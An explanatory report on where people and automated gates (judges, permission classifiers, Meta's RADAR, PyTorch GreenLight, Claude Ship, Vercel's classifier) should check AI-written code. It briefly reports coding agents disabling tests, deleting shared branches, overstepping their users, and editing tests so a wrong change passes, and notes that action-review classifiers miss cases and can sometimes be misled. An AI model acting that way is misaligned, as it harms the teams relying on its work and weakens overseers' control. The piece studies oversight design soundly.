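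The judge ran last and compared the edit with the original prompt, because some agents did work that nobody had requested, such as restructuring code or disabling unreliable tests. It vetoed about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrected its work in half of those, so about one session in eight never passed the judge. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's accuracy, so it did not know how many of those sessions had produced sound changes.

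InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that two Spotify engineers said in March that the judge had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes. The company removed it as models improved, and found that verification steps in the agent's prompt were enough. The judge had apparently been useful earlier. ZenML's *Scaling AI-Driven Code Automation and Engineering Productivity at Spotify* (2026), a third-party summary, reports that it raised Honk's success rate from 20–30 percent to about 80 percent in early versions. The version Spotify described in December can't account for that gain, because its judge led to a correction in only about one session in eight.

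A judge that helps a weak agent can thus start blocking good work once the agent improves. Spotify has not published defect rates from before and after the judge's removal, so the effect on defects is unknown. Telling an agent to check its own work is also weaker than using a gate, because the agent can ignore the instruction.

Honk still relies on fixed gates, and opens a pull request only after a separate service has built and validated the branch. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* adds that lint rules now immediately flag an agent's use of patterns the company discourages. These rules cover one part of good judgement that Spotify could write down.

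Stripe, the payments company, has code control the sequence of work and gives an agent the steps that need flexibility. Stripe's *Minions* calls these sequences blueprints. An agent handles steps such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", while ordinary code runs the linters and pushes the changes. Stripe reasons that writing code for the small decisions it can anticipate saves tokens and gives the agent fewer chances to make mistakes.

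At Stripe, linters run before the first push, so the agent doesn't use up a CI run on a formatting error. CI then runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million and applies any automatic fixes. If a failure remains, the agent gets one more attempt. After the second CI run, the branch goes back to the person who requested the work. Stripe stops at two runs because it expects diminishing returns from further rounds, each of which uses tokens, computing power and time.

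The flow Stripe describes has no agent-judged gate, so people have to check whether a change does what someone wanted. Each week the company merges more than 1,300 pull requests that contain no human-written code, and people review all of them. In *Stripe Minions*, a talk from May, Gray (2026) still describes a flow that ends with a pull request for review.

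## Where a person should decide

Stripe has people review every agent-written change before it merges. A team can also have a person approve the specification and plan before the agent starts, individual actions while it works, or the release of merged code to users. These checkpoints all take up the same people's time, so a team has to weigh the harm each one prevents against the time it takes.

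### When a checkpoint pays for itself

A human checkpoint is worth having when

chance of a remaining defect × share a person would catch × loss > cost of the review

The loss is the extra harm a defect does if it gets past this point. If a gradual release would expose the shop's tax error after a few hundred orders, the loss is limited to the invoices for those orders. The cost of the review includes the cost of waiting for it.

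In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, tests and a judge whose errors were unrelated to each other let 865 changes through, of which 10 (1.2 percent) were defective. Suppose a review takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, and the engineer catches half the defects. Reviewing all 865 changes costs $51,900 and catches 5 defects, or about $10,400 per defect. The checkpoint is worth the cost only if a defect that gets through does more than about $10,400 of harm on average.

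The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Situation | Break-even loss per defect |
|---|---|
| 1.2% defective, half caught, $60 per review | $10,400 |
| Tired reviewers catch only a tenth | $51,900 |
| A quick $20 review catches a quarter | $6,900 |
| People see only riskier changes, 10% of which are defective | $1,200 |

Few teams know what share of defects their reviewers catch. They can estimate it by warning reviewers in advance, then adding some changes with known defects to the review queue and removing those changes before they merge.

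### The specification and the plan

At the planning stage, a person can judge whether the work is worth doing. Machine gates can check code against a specification, but they usually have nothing to check the specification against. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes AI-written changes to Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine. Many are correct but solve the wrong problem, solve a problem nobody has, or patch a symptom without fixing its cause. Someone who knows the system could often spot this in a one-page plan, before there are 1,000 lines of code to read.

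In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) recommends that people decide the product's purpose, the system's design and the standard of quality at the planning stage. He imagines an agent that has to add GitHub as a login option to a screen with room for only three. The agent removes an existing option that customers use and updates the tests to match, so every check passes. A person reading the plan could have asked what would happen to the existing options.

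Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. The gap doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, because some plan rejections may express a preference for another approach, and most permission requests are for harmless commands.

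A delay at this stage holds up one task, and the agent can work on another meanwhile. In Osmani's demonstration pipeline, one feature took 7 minutes with no rejections, and another took 56 minutes with two rejections and a human decision. However, the features differed, and Osmani doesn't separate the waiting from the rework. The pipeline also stopped one task to request information, and Osmani couldn't tell where to put the answer. A checkpoint should show the question and give the person an obvious place to answer it.

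An agent can also write the specification so fluently that nobody thinks about it. In *A practical guide to risk-based code review*, Buenahora (2026) reports a warning about this from Martin Nettling, an engineering director at the software company Tealium. Nettling says that writing a task description properly makes two people confirm that they understand the task the same way, but if an agent writes it and both people skim it, they may still disagree about the task. In Anthropic's insurance example, Claude asks the employee questions before it writes intent.md, so the employee still does some of that thinking.

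### Single actions while the agent works

Many coding agents ask before they run a command that could do damage, so the user can confirm that they intended it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's internal incident log records a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from the shared repository.

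Permission prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day, and an agent that has to wait for answers can't work overnight. People also stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93 percent in March, and it was 97 percent in August. A high rate is reasonable when most commands are harmless, so users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its staff who use Codex let it run any command that begins with "python", which allows it to do almost anything.

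In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a feature that has a second agent decide whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. The sandbox is a restricted environment where Codex normally works and can read files, edit the project and run local commands. When Codex tries to do something outside it, such as contact a website, the second agent approves or denies the action based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect.

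*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of Auto-review inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were 3 interruptions instead of 720. The sandbox prevented more interruptions than Auto-review did, since its fixed boundary let 93 percent of the actions run without any review.

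The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. In a separate test, Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that, compared with traditional security systems, it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". It can judge a request that no rule covers, but it can't guarantee stopping a particular command. Testers who tried to mislead it sometimes succeeded, and it doesn't review what happens inside the sandbox.

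Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code starts with fixed rules that allow actions such as reading files and editing the project. A classifier judges the remaining actions in two stages. A quick filter that leans toward blocking checks all of them, and a slower stage uses reasoning to recheck those it flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

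In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who was paying attention could have corrected that mistake.

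Anthropic published a study in August that tested how attentive people are to permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

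The classifier also stopped 137 of the 143 commands that the testers stopped, so adding the testers' answers to the classifier's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. In this setting, asking a person about every action as a backup would have achieved very little.

The testers would probably have done better on their own projects, because here they were working on unfamiliar code with nothing of their own to lose. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits fatigue, but testers who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. Anthropic makes auto mode, which outperformed the testers, and doesn't report how often either one blocked harmless commands in this study.

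The study is strong evidence against relying on a long series of routine approvals, but weaker evidence against relying on an engineer to judge one unusual request about a database they run. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for new terminal sessions.

A team can let a sandbox and a classifier handle routine actions and ask a person only about a short list of irreversible ones. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve". Auto mode also returns to manual approvals after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

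### Merge

At merge, a person can compare the finished code with what they know about the system and its history. DataFusion received a series of patches from different contributors to how it plans subqueries (database queries nested inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for a new query and introduced bugs that produced wrong results. Lamb and the other maintainers stopped accepting the patches and started on a general design. A gate that judges one change at a time could have passed every patch.

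People are much less reliable at finding mechanical problems than problems that require judgement. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had Claude turn 4,176 review comments and summaries from one open-source team into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 recently merged changes. Human reviewers had raised 43 percent of the problems that required judgement, but only 22 percent of the style problems, 9 percent of the missing tests and 5 percent of the problems that CI could detect. The 43 percent is probably too high, because Claude derived the checks from the same reviewers' comments. The low rates for mechanical problems are a good reason to check for them with fixed code.

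Many of the problems that nobody raised did little harm in the short term. Cate traced 345 of them and found that a later fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same changes. But no change was followed for more than six weeks, and this comparison can't detect a poor design that slows the team down a year later.

How much a person catches also depends on the size of the change. Buenahora cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found far fewer defects once they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting or went faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, reading a 1,500-line change takes three hours. Reviewers can ask for a version that is easier to read. Lamb sent back a change to DataFusion with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests, and the version the project eventually merged had 191.

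In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on GitHub between January and July 2025. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

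Yu and colleagues think reviewers became less careful as their workload grew. In the same repositories, approvals of human-written changes fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. But the agents were also improving, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. The study has no measure of code quality that could separate these explanations.

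*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, found that the remaining comments were just as specific and just as likely to ask for action. This is some evidence against the idea that people had stopped reading, but it can't show how carefully they read the changes they approved without comment. Such approvals were already common before agents wrote much code. Voss, a software blogger, cites research presented in 2024 on five large projects, where reviewers approved 64.7 percent of changes without comment.

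*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer merged. The data cover 802 developers up to April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
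|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly over the same period. AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people would have caught, or the lost human comments may rarely have concerned faults serious enough to cause a revert. Reverts also can't show a gradual loss of maintainability, as He and colleagues point out.

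At one company, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from their first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in open-source projects, where AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies also disagree about whether agents' changes are larger and whether projects accept them more often. A team should therefore measure its own review times before deciding how much review it has time for.

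If a team doesn't decide which changes can skip human review, some may skip it because reviewers fall behind. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high AI use, the median review took more than five times as long, and merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani notes that nobody had decided to stop reviewing those changes. The unreviewed changes could easily have included risky ones.

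### Release

Before a release, a person can consider how the merged changes behave together and what is happening outside the repository. A shop's manager may know that a holiday sale starts tomorrow, or that the only engineer who understands the payment system is on leave. Machine gates rarely have this information.

People can also decide which changes need a slow, expensive test. Nettling's team at Tealium upgraded a library, then spent a week running load tests, which measure how a system performs under heavy use. The upgrade had halved performance, so the team rolled it back. No agent had caught the problem, because none was running a week-long test. A load test is a deterministic gate, but few teams can run one on every change, so someone has to choose which changes get one.

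A delay in approving a release holds up every change in it, including urgent fixes, but one decision covers them all. If a release contains 200 changes and 1.2 percent of changes are defective, it has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one defect. Rereading all 200 at half an hour each would take 100 hours and still miss some defects. The person approving the release can do more good by deciding how many customers get it first, which measurements should stop it, and who will be watching.

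If a change deletes a column of customer data or emails every customer, stopping the release won't undo it, so a person should approve that step before it runs, even if the rest of the release goes out automatically. By default, Anthropic's auto mode blocks agents from deploying to production unless the user has authorised it.

### How much of the code people should read

Most of the disagreement about human checkpoints concerns the merge. Lamb wants people who understand DataFusion to make sure every change makes sense for the whole system. Open changes rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, so the project limited contributors without merge rights to three open changes each. It also began closing changes whose authors ignored comments or replied with unedited agent output.

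Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that a person has made a decision. Lamb noticed other maintainers approving changes apparently because an agent had approved them, and now tries to recheck approved changes before they merge. Cortex, the software company where Buenahora works, also requires a person to sign off on every change, but its review bot recommends how much effort to spend on each one. The bot can request corrections but can't approve changes. GitHub similarly presents AI review as a way to free developers for decisions that need their judgement.

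Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, argues that people who inspect every line become a bottleneck and should instead supervise the process, which he calls being "on the loop". If an agent calculates a shop's tax wrongly, a person "in the loop" corrects the function or tells the agent to correct it. A person on the loop changes the specifications, checks or instructions that allowed the error, for example by giving full and discounted prices separate types. This takes longer the first time, but it protects later changes from the same error.

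Some teams go further and run what Cate calls software factories, where no person writes or reviews the code and automated checks determine whether it is good enough. In Morris's account, this appeals to teams because users care about what software does and tidy code matters only as a means to that, so people don't need to read untidy code if agents can maintain it. Morris replies that agents also work faster and get stuck less often in well-structured code.

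Lamb knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. One maintainer's experience can't rule out such systems, but anyone who wants to run a software factory should be able to point to such a system with a good record. The company that He and colleagues studied is a poor example, because people still reviewed about two-thirds of its changes, and the unreviewed ones may have been the safest.

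For most business software, Morris's approach fits the break-even test best, as long as people still read the changes where a defect could be very expensive. Unlike correcting a single function, it lowers the defect rate of future changes. It requires people who know the code well enough to notice which check is missing.

### Keeping people familiar with the code

Review also keeps the team familiar with its own code. The break-even test omits this benefit, but a team can add a rough value for it. If the understanding gained from each $60 review saves $20 of work later, the net cost is $40, and the break-even loss in the original example falls from $10,400 to about $6,900.

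A person can approve a change without understanding it. Osmani merged a feature for marking favourites after its tests passed and it seemed to work in the browser. When he returned a few days later to adjust it, he couldn't explain how it worked and had to study it step by step. He had been running several agent sessions at once, which left him little time to absorb what each one produced.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found signs that people in open-source AI projects are reading code less closely. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half between early 2024 and mid-2026, including on changes with no detectable AI involvement. Since contributors were submitting much more code, part of the fall may reflect longer changes that don't need proportionally more comments. They also quote Daniel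 Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

One proposed check is a comprehension audit, which tests people's understanding directly. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, and the people responsible for it explain it without AI assistance. Together, those people must know its design, how the code behaves and how they produced it. If they can't explain it, they pause further work on it, and any release that depends on it, until they can. The auditors give short notice so that people can't cram.

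Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and nobody has tried them in practice. An ordinary software team could start with a much smaller weekly check, in which someone picks a recently merged change and asks its owner to explain, without an agent's help, how it works and what would break if it failed. An owner who can't answer would be poorly prepared to fix it during an outage, and the team can have them study it before they approve more changes in that part of the code.

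## Letting low-risk changes merge without a person: Meta's system

When a change is very unlikely to contain a defect, having a second person review it is rarely worth the cost. If reviews again cost $60 and catch half the defects, but only one change in 1,000 is defective, the loss per defect at which review breaks even rises to $120,000. To skip these reviews, a team has to identify low-risk changes before anyone reads them. Meta has published the fullest account of a system that does this, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review).

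Meta used to require a review of every change (Meta, 2022). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how growth in code output made this rule hard to keep. Within a year, the number of significant lines of code per change landed by a person rose by 105.9 percent, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code (2.059 × 1.51). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although they don't report by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

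### Who or what wrote the change

Suppose the online shop ran a copy of RADAR and had an agent that deletes unused code. The agent proposes removing a function that once printed paper gift certificates, because it can find no other code that calls the function.

RADAR first separates changes by people from changes by programs, then sorts the programs into three types. A fixed codemod is a script that makes the same edit in many files, such as renaming a function wherever it appears. Since its rules determine each edit, people approve the codemod once, and its changes skip both the risk score and the model reviewer. Other codemods use a language model to write the edits. Their output varies from file to file, so each change has to pass the checks individually.

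Meta's agent, RACER, works from runbooks, which are prompts each written for one kind of job, such as removing dead code or adding tests. RACER lands about 3,000 changes a week, and 59 percent of its changes land without a person revising them.

RADAR checks each runbook's record. Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) and had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. It must also have landed a minimum number of changes, so a new runbook has to build its record under human review. RADAR may treat identical edits from two runbooks differently if one has a history of reverts. The shop's runbook has landed 400 changes in 60 days with three reverts and no incidents, so its latest change can continue.

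A good record is evidence only about the model and prompt that produced it, so a team that copies this rule should consider restarting the 60 days whenever it changes either one. Meta also caps how many changes a runbook can land in a day, to limit the damage if it fails. The caps range from 10 for some runbooks to 2,000 for high-volume ones with established records. Some runbooks can never land changes automatically, including those that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes any runbook with certain words in its name, such as "test", to keep agents from altering the test infrastructure unsupervised.

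### Exclusions and the risk score

Whoever makes a change, RADAR sends it to a person if it touches open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, or code covered by the financial controls of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. The shop's tax fix would probably go to a person, however simple it was, because the tax totals feed the accounts. The agent's change to the function for printing gift certificates doesn't affect the accounts, so it goes on to the risk score.

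Meta's Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, chiefly a production incident. Meta built it to decide which changes could still land during a code freeze, when teams hold back most changes. It now uses the score in about 20 features. RADAR compares the score with a percentile threshold. A threshold of P20 admits the 20 percent of changes with the lowest predicted risk, and P50 admits the lowest 50 percent.

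| Source of the change | What qualifies the source | Does a model read each change? | Usual risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed codemod | People have approved the codemod | No | None |
| Codemod that uses a language model | People have reviewed its configuration | Yes | P20 |
| Agent runbook | A clean 60-day record | Yes | P50 for runbooks on an approved list, P20 for others |
| Person | A suitable role or recent experience, and an on-call rotation | Yes | P5 |

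The agent's change scores at the 32nd percentile. Its runbook is on the approved list, so the P50 threshold applies and the change passes. It would have failed at P20, and at P5, the threshold for changes developers submit by hand. Developers probably face a stricter limit because their work varies so much. A runbook does one narrow job and has a record of doing it, while a developer might edit a comment and the login system on the same day.

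A percentile only ranks changes against one another. If a new model made every change twice as risky, half of them would still pass P50 once the team recalculated the ranking. A team that uses percentiles therefore needs to keep checking how often the changes that pass cause trouble.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One organisation sets the limit for bots so loosely that the score has almost no effect and the model reviewer makes the decision. The funnel can therefore have fewer working layers than it was designed to have.

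### The model reviewer and the delay

A model reviewer then reads the edit itself. It sorts each part of the change into categories that Meta considers safe, such as dead code removal, formatting, documentation, added logging and new tests. It also looks for risk signals, including bugs, security holes, performance problems and large structural changes. It sends any change with a risk signal to a person, and accepts the others only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

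The reviewer can also accept some changes to what the program does, if it judges them correct and low-risk, so the system's safety depends on the reviewer's judgement as well as on the list of categories. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer is wrong, or whether its confidence scores are calibrated.

In the shop's case, the reviewer classifies the edit as dead code removal with a confidence of 9 and accepts it. Before landing an accepted change from a bot, RADAR waits for a period that Meta can configure, during which anyone reviewing the change can reject it. An engineer at the shop looks through the waiting changes and recognises the function, which a nightly job calls by a name stored in a configuration file. The agent didn't search that file. She rejects the change, and the rejection counts against the runbook's record.

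If she had been on holiday, the function would have disappeared and the nightly job would have failed. The delay gives people a chance to object but doesn't require anyone to look at the change. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, far too many for people to inspect during the wait. Adams and colleagues don't report how many changes people stopped during the delay, so it is unclear whether it adds much protection.

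### When a person submits the change

A person's change goes through two rounds. For the change to qualify for the first, called RADAR Verification, its author must work in an engineering or data role or have committed more than ten changes in the past year. The author must also be associated with an on-call rotation, so that someone can respond if the change causes trouble. Engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The change must be finished, no reviewer may have rejected it, and its CI results must be in an allowed state. RADAR also searches for forbidden phrases and file types before it applies the risk score and the model reviewer.

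If the change passes, its author can land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then checks it against stricter criteria, which the paper doesn't list. If the change meets those too, no other person needs to review it, even after landing. The author can still wait for a human reviewer.

Deferred review saves waiting time but little reading time, because a colleague still has to read the change later. By then the change has landed, and the reviewer can only have it reverted or corrected, so deferred review suits only changes whose effects the team can undo.

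The distinction between people and bots is also unclear because, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, people use AI to write changes they submit under their own names. In those cases, the label identifies who is accountable for the code, which helps in deciding who should respond to a failure, but it doesn't show how closely that person read the code.

### Half a million reviewed changes

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. They report that RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of the underlying faults. That conclusion supports Meta's approach, although people who know how a failure happened may find it hard to judge what a reviewer would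 have noticed beforehand.

The differences in the rates are too large to be chance. But RADAR chose these changes because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. In the paper's example, using the risk score to flag the riskiest 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the remaining changes, even if people review every change. RADAR is usually more selective than that, because its thresholds exclude at least half of changes and its other rules exclude more. Selection alone could account for most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

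Skipping human review could even have increased the number of incidents. If these changes would have caused incidents at a hundredth of the rate of other changes with human review, but did so at a fiftieth without it, then skipping review doubled the incidents they caused. The published figures neither rule this out nor show that it happened. Settling the question would require comparing RADAR's changes with equally low-risk changes that people reviewed, ideally with changes assigned to the two groups at random. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their assignment was not random.

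The comparison group also changes as RADAR grows. When RADAR takes easy changes out of the human review queue, the changes left behind are riskier on average. Their incident rate rises, so RADAR looks better by comparison even if its own rate stays the same. The total number of incidents across the company would be more informative, but Adams and colleagues publish only ratios.

The revert and incident rates are both calculated per reviewed change, and the reviewed changes include about 204,000 that RADAR did not land. If the reverts and incidents were counted only among changes that RADAR landed, the rates per landed change are about 1.6 times as high (535,290 ÷ 331,720). The revert rate would then be just over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. If the count also includes changes that RADAR handed to people, human reviewers deserve part of the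 credit for the low rates.

The paper doesn't divide the results by source, so it is also unclear which parts of the funnel produced them. At 3,000 changes a week, RACER would have needed more than two years to land 331,720 changes, so most of them probably came from people or codemods. If fixed codemods made a large share of the changes, the results are better evidence for vetting a script once than for letting a model approve changes.

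Incidents and reverts are also imperfect measures of harm. Adams and colleagues note that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, that some reverts are only precautionary, and that the cause can be hard to identify when several changes land close together.

### Looser thresholds and faster reviews

Meta relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31 percent of eligible changes, but they don't give the earlier rate, so the size of any increase is unknown. They conclude that safety stayed stable, but their figures for reverts and incidents combine changes reviewed before and after the threshold change. Meta may also have changed the models or admitted new sources at the same time.

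Starting with a strict threshold and loosening it still makes sense, but another team can't use this record to decide how far to loosen it. A quarter of all changes fall between P25 and P50, and all of them have a higher predicted risk than the changes admitted before. An average over everything RADAR has reviewed could hide a problem in that group.

The paper also reports that the median time from submitting a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes, but a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. If the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, they took 4.3 times as long, and the reduction is about 77 percent. If it means they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70 percent. Either would be a large saving, but the paper doesn't make clear which is meant.

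The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 percent lower, but small, simple changes tend to get through review faster whoever reads them. Adams and colleagues describe their method as similar to difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing how two groups change over the same period. They don't publish the model's full specification, so readers can't check how well it separates RADAR's effect from that of the changes' simplicity. They also don't measure how many hours of human reading RADAR saved or how reviewers used that time.

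Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Adams and colleagues write that a network analysis found the trade-off between speed and shared knowledge "currently favorable", because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review. The paper gives no figures from this analysis. The argument is plausible for deleting dead code, which would teach a colleague little, but it weakens as RADAR approves more changes to what the software does.

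Meta also has a large shared repository, extensive automated tests and gradual releases with quick rollbacks. The tests and gradual releases can still catch a fault that RADAR misses. A team with few tests that releases to every customer at once would take a greater risk by using the same thresholds. It might also have too few past incidents to train a useful risk score, in which case a short list of permitted change types would be a safer start.

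Meta's experience is good evidence that a large company can let hundreds of thousands of selected changes merge without a person while the incident rate for those changes stays low. It doesn't show that RADAR is as good as a human reviewer on the same changes.

### PyTorch's GreenLight

Automatic approval is spreading to other teams. When Anthropic introduced Code Review in March 2026, it still described approval as a person's decision. By September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) had announced that administrators could let Copilot approve changes, although the feature is off by default.

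PyTorch, an open-source neural network library that began at Meta, has adopted a version of RADAR called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that an AI reviewer can now approve pull requests from the project's maintainers.

In its May plan, PyTorch (2026) limited automatic approval to maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files they are editing. Changes from outside contributors would still need a person's approval. The stated aim was to remove delay for changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for landing them.

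This restriction makes the author a large part of the safeguard. PyTorch's norms require people who use AI instead of writing code by hand to read every line and take responsibility for it. In May, the project also refused to accept unreviewed AI-written code into its main repository. If authors follow those norms, they still read the code themselves, and GreenLight removes only the second reader. The AI reviewer can't tell whether the author has read the code, and a maintainer running several agents at once may be tempted to skim.

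Meta's results are limited evidence for GreenLight, because RADAR's published rules exclude open-source code. A fault in PyTorch is also harder to undo, because users install the library on their own machines.

### Anthropic's Claude Ship

Claude Ship lets each team write its own approval rules. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that it entered beta in the week of November 24. It packages Code Review, PR Steward and Claude Approvals, the three agents that Osmani described. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, PR Steward leaves approving and merging to the team, while Claude Approvals can approve a change where the team's policy allows it.

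The policy is a file in the repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, each rule specifies which paths it covers, how many people must approve and whether Claude may approve too. The shop could require two people for billing code and one for sample data used in tests. If a change touches both, the stricter rule applies. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier, a model that assesses something about the change, such as its risk. The Claude Code team uses a classifier to assign its own risk tiers. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes another classifier, which always sends payment and authentication changes to a person.

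Claude Ship has no fixed list of changes that a person must read, so the protection depends on how the team sets it up. A change can merge without independent human review in several ways:

- The policy requires one person, and the change's author counts as that person.
- The policy requires nobody, and a bot wrote the change.
- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude's approval satisfies that rule.
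- The team never makes the Claude Approvals check a requirement for merging, so the check can't block anything.

Claude can also approve a change that no agent has reviewed, because a rule that permits approval doesn't start Code Review. To prevent this, the team has to make a passing review a condition of approval. Claude Approvals can't read CI results, so tests need to remain a separate required check. RADAR's path for people's changes already includes both the model reviewer's verdict and the CI requirement.

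Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, supports a written approval policy but objects to Anthropic's permissive starter policy because it leaves the files that instruct coding agents unguarded. Mawer also argues that classifiers should be able to add reviewers but not remove them. Under that rule, the shop might require one reviewer for ordinary code and none for help pages, and a classifier could call in a person if a help page contained a suspicious script. If the classifier missed the script, the change would be handled as if there were no classifier. The drawback is that even a safe change to ordinary code would always need a reviewer, which is the work RADAR is meant to save.

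## Introducing automatic approval in steps and measuring its effect

In April 2026, Vercel published a comparison between its automatically approved changes and similar changes that people had read. Meta published no such comparison for its own changes. Vercel had planned its move to automatic approval as an experiment, with a baseline, three phases and conditions for stopping. The experiment covered one large repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 changes a week, and before the experiment every change needed a person's approval.

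### The baseline

Vercel began by measuring what its reviews were doing. Changes took 29 hours on average to get from "ready for review" to merged. More than half of them got an approval with no comment, and 18 percent got a cursory approval in under five minutes. Other teams review in much the same way. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged changes in 261 repositories, where 62 percent of approvals contained no words. (Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on the changes they approve.)

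Vercel's conclusion that mandatory review was "theater" goes further than these figures support. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment, and developers may take more care when they know a colleague will review their work. The baseline better supports the claim that many reviews could be dropped with little loss, though it doesn't identify which ones.

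A team has to record its baseline before it changes anything. Vercel knew that it reverted 1.7 percent of changes and how often it rolled the live site back to an earlier version. A team can also test automatic approval on past changes. Before building its automated reviewer, Rewind ran a simulated version on about 3,000 past changes to estimate how many it would approve, how often its decisions would differ from those of the human reviewers, and what it would cost.

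### A classifier and two fixed rules

Vercel's classifier is a Gemini model that reads a change's title, description and diff, then labels it high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes include those to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features behind a disabled flag. Each assessment costs about 5 cents.

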